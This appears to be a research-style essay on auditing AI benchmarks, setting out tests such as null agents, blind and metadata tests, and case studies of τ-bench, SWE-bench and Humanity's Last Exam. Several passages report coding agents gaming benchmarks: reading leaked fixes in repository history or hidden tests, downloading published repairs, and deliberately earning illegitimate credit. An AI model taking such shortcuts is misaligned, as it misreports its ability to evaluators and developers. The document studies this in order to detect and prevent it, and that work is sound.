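### Changing one thing and predicting the result

An experiment can reveal flaws that a structural audit misses. The tester changes one thing, predicts how that would affect a sound benchmark's results, and compares the prediction with the actual results.

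| Test | What the tester changes | Result on a sound benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Removes all effort | Near zero, except where inaction is right |
| Correct solution | Submits work known to be right | Full marks |
| Blind test | Withholds the question or evidence | No better than chance |
| Metadata test | Supplies only the metadata, or removes it | Chance with metadata alone, little change without it |
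| Altered evidence | Changes a fact that determines the answer | A good system changes its answer |
| Weak against strong | Runs systems of known ability | The stronger one scores clearly higher |

The first test takes little space to report. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, reports that an agent that sent one fixed reply and used no tools passed none of 397 tasks. For the metadata test, Toufah and colleagues cite a study of a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays. The model's predictions fell to chance on a test set in which fractures were equally common across patient and hospital variables.

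### What a correct solution can show

The correct-solution test runs a reference solution through the scorer, and it would have exposed the flaw in GPT-5.4's interval-merging task. But benchmark makers often write their tests around the reference solution, so it is the correct solution least likely to fail. The SWE-bench item that requires a function called "get_annotation" accepts the reference patch and rejects equally good patches that use another name. It is better to run the test with a solution written by someone who hasn't seen the reference.

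Structural audits also miss wrong answer keys. Submitting the official answer to a faulty question in Humanity's Last Exam earns full marks, so an expert has to work out the answer independently to find the error.

Testers should also submit wrong solutions that look right. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a model write variants of the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified, and three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the original. The tests are too strict if an equivalent variant fails and too weak if a faulty one passes. In one Django item, the code gives a password to a program that accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but the test uses only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

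The team strengthened the tests for about half the items. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. Models wrote these tests, so some may be stricter than the issue requires, although the team looked for such tests and loosened them.

A correct solution also doesn't show that a repaired task is free of leaks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which they had blocked access to the fix in the repository history. The old exploit no longer worked, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. In a task from another benchmark, three models had downloaded a robot description they were supposed to reconstruct. After the team blocked network access, one of nine attempts passed legitimately. The team,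 which works at Scale AI, therefore reruns agents after each repair and audits any new passes, though it has demonstrated this on only three tasks.

### The cases against the tests

In the next table, "caught" means someone ran the test, or a close equivalent, and it exposed the fault. Most of the other entries are inferences from how the fault works.

| Fault | Null agent | Correct solution | Blind test | Metadata test | Altered evidence | Weak against strong |
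|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: inaction passes | caught | misses | would catch | misses | would catch | depends |
| FieldWorkArena: validator accepts any message | caught | misses | would catch | would catch | would catch | would catch |
| SWE-bench: repair in later history | misses | misses | depends | caught | would catch | misses |
| CMMD: serial numbers predict diagnosis | misses | misses | misses | caught | depends | misses |
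| Ukrainian exam: options reveal the key | misses | misses | caught | misses | depends | misses |
| Interval task: scorer ignores the answer | misses | would catch | would catch | would catch | would catch | caught |
| Transport protocol item: no knowledge needed | misses | misses | would catch | misses | would catch | would catch |
| Humanity's Last Exam: wrong keys | misses | caught, if the answer is independent | misses | misses | misses | depends |
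| Image benchmarks: picture not needed | misses | misses | caught | misses | would catch | depends |

The null agent and the correct solution together catch four of the nine faults, and they usually take the fewest resources to run. In the other five, a system can reach the right answer by the wrong method, and a blind or metadata test is needed to expose this. The four tests would catch all nine faults, but only if they are set up correctly. Toufah's team found CMMD's leak only when it gave the classifier the serial numbers, and the model that Ovcharov used to clean the Ukrainian exam was too weak to find everything that GPT-5.6 could exploit.

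Comparing a weak system with a strong one is a poor test for leaks, because the stronger system may be better at finding them. It would then score higher, as it would if the benchmark measured ability.

The audit of five safety benchmarks isn't in the table because it was itself an altered-evidence test, and some of its edits never reached the scorer. Any of the six tests can similarly pass without checking anything, so each needs to be tried on a benchmark with a planted fault.

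### τ-bench through all six tests

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of τ-bench's scorer that needed no model. The researchers replayed a recorded run that had passed, and it scored 1. When they changed one database entry to a wrong value in the correct format, the score fell to 0. A run with a wrong required answer also scored 0. The scorer therefore passes the correct-solution test and can reject wrong work in the right form. But an empty run passed five of the 115 shop tasks, slightly fewer than Zhu's team found with its null agent.

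The remaining tests need an agent. For a blind test, the tester could hide the customer's request. An agent with nothing to act on should score zero, but if it leaves the database alone, it will pass the same 19 airline tasks as the null agent. Hiding the company policy would be more informative. An agent that still refused the right refunds must be following some rule other than the written policy, such as refusing everyone.

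The metadata test has little metadata to use, because during a run the agent sees the policy, the tools and the conversation. The tester could alter the evidence by making a non-refundable ticket refundable and updating the target database to match. A good agent would pass both versions, but an agent that does nothing would fail the altered one.

GPT-4o easily beats the null agent on the shop tasks but not on the airline tasks. Anyone comparing two real models would also have to use the same scaffold, the code that connects the model to its tools, for both. τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, one of which ends the run if the model makes a formatting error in a tool call, while another lets the run continue.

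All this supports only a limited criticism of τ-bench. Its scorer can distinguish right actions from wrong ones, but on tasks that require no action, it can't distinguish an agent that correctly decided not to act from one that simply did nothing.

### Where the faults lie and which way they push

How much work a repair takes depends largely on where the fault is. If the fault is in the scorer, the benchmark's makers can often fix it and rescore the saved responses. If information leaks through the test environment, such as through a repository's history, they have to run the agents again, because the agents would have behaved differently without the leak. Experts have to rewrite faulty items, and fixing a faulty calibration requires a wider range of reference systems.

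Faults also differ in their effect on scores. Leaked answers and credit for inaction raise scores, while wrong answer keys and overly strict tests usually lower them. A scorer that gives every answer 0.1 makes all scores the same.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) shows how much benchmark faults can lower scores. Physicists reviewed questions, reference solutions and models' answers on six benchmarks. After they corrected or excluded the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. Part of the rise may come from excluding questions, since the corrected scores cover only those that remained. Most of the audited answers that scorers had first marked wrong reflected faults in the benchmark. But reviewers who concentrate on failures will miss answers that passed when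 they shouldn't have, such as the patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected.

Some faults matter only once systems are good enough to exploit them. Luo and colleagues had models read the records of 3,810 successful runs and look for evidence that an agent had deliberately earned credit illegitimately. In SWE-bench Pro, the repair had been in the history all along, but on tasks that all the compared models had passed, they found such evidence on 24% of tasks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 73% for its later model Fable 5.

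The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks, but that explains little of the drop, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the tasks that both models passed. The runs also differed in their access to the history and the web, which might explain more. The exact rates are uncertain too. When two of the researchers classified 39 runs as earned or unearned, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25.

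### Exploitable is not the same as exploited

A benchmark maker could fairly argue that a possible exploit doesn't show that any published score is inflated. BenchJack's attack programs searched for loopholes, whereas most agents are trying to do the task. FieldWorkArena's validator would have accepted an empty object, but the scores in the FieldWorkArena paper came from a different program.

Even a leak in a model's input may have little effect on its performance. Ovcharov cites a study of models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal cases from text that often revealed the result. When the researchers removed that language, performance barely fell.

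Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, measured how often this happens with coding agents. They ran three open models on two benchmarks and used three judging models to review the record of every run. With network access and ordinary instructions, between 36% and 72% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual passed with the help of a shortcut, such as downloading the published repair. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the range was 3% to 8%. Agents still tried shortcuts in 56% to 89% of the DeepSWE runs, but there was presumably less for them to find.

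A model that uses a shortcut may also be able to pass without it. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, passed using a shortcut in 72% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. When the researchers told it to work independently, shortcut-assisted passes fell to 6% of runs, but its score fell only from 89.6% to 76.9%. Shortcuts had therefore inflated its score by closer to 13 points than 72.

The objection is right that an exploit shows only what a benchmark permits. An auditor needs records of real runs to show that a score is inflated. But someone who sees only a score can't assume that it is free of cheating. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a good way to handle this. The company found that all four agent benchmarks it used could be exploited, removed the repository history leaks, then checked its own runs for cheating and found no significant cases. This supports the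 company's own scores, but not scores that others obtained before the leaks were closed.

### Whether rankings survive

Another defence of flawed benchmarks is that people mainly use them to rank systems, and a ranking can be right even when every score is wrong. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He points out that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a small collection of tiny images, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size, and the main ImageNet-era models ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch. Accuracy doesn't carry over between datasets in this way, so Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

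Simple arithmetic shows when this defence works for a flawed benchmark. If system A is better than system B,

observed lead = real lead + (inflation of A's score − inflation of B's score)

A flawed benchmark still ranks two models in the right order unless the flaw helps the weaker model more than the stronger one by at least the size of the real lead. In Cursor's test, for example, the leak narrowed Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Composer 2.5 without reversing it. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam and filtering the 18 image benchmarks also left the rankings almost unchanged.

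Rankings change more easily when scores are close. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that an earlier effort to add tests to SWE-bench changed 11 of 45 positions on Verified and 18 of 44 on a smaller version. The top two agents on Verified had been 0.8 points apart, or four tasks. With the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while the second fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. But the standard error of a score near 78% on 500 tasks is about 1.8 points, so the original order of the top few agents was already uncertain, which weakens these changes as evidence against Hardt's argument.

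Even ImageNet's rankings might not hold on a noisier test set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) calculates that ResNet-18, a small image model, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images were 6% higher. The ranking did not reverse on ImageNet itself.

Hardt doesn't claim that the old stability extends to language models. Their developers choose different training data, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order at the top. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), Quanta Magazine summarised his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

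A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only a correct ranking. An airline deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds needs to know how often the agent gets them wrong, because even the top-ranked agent may make too many mistakes.
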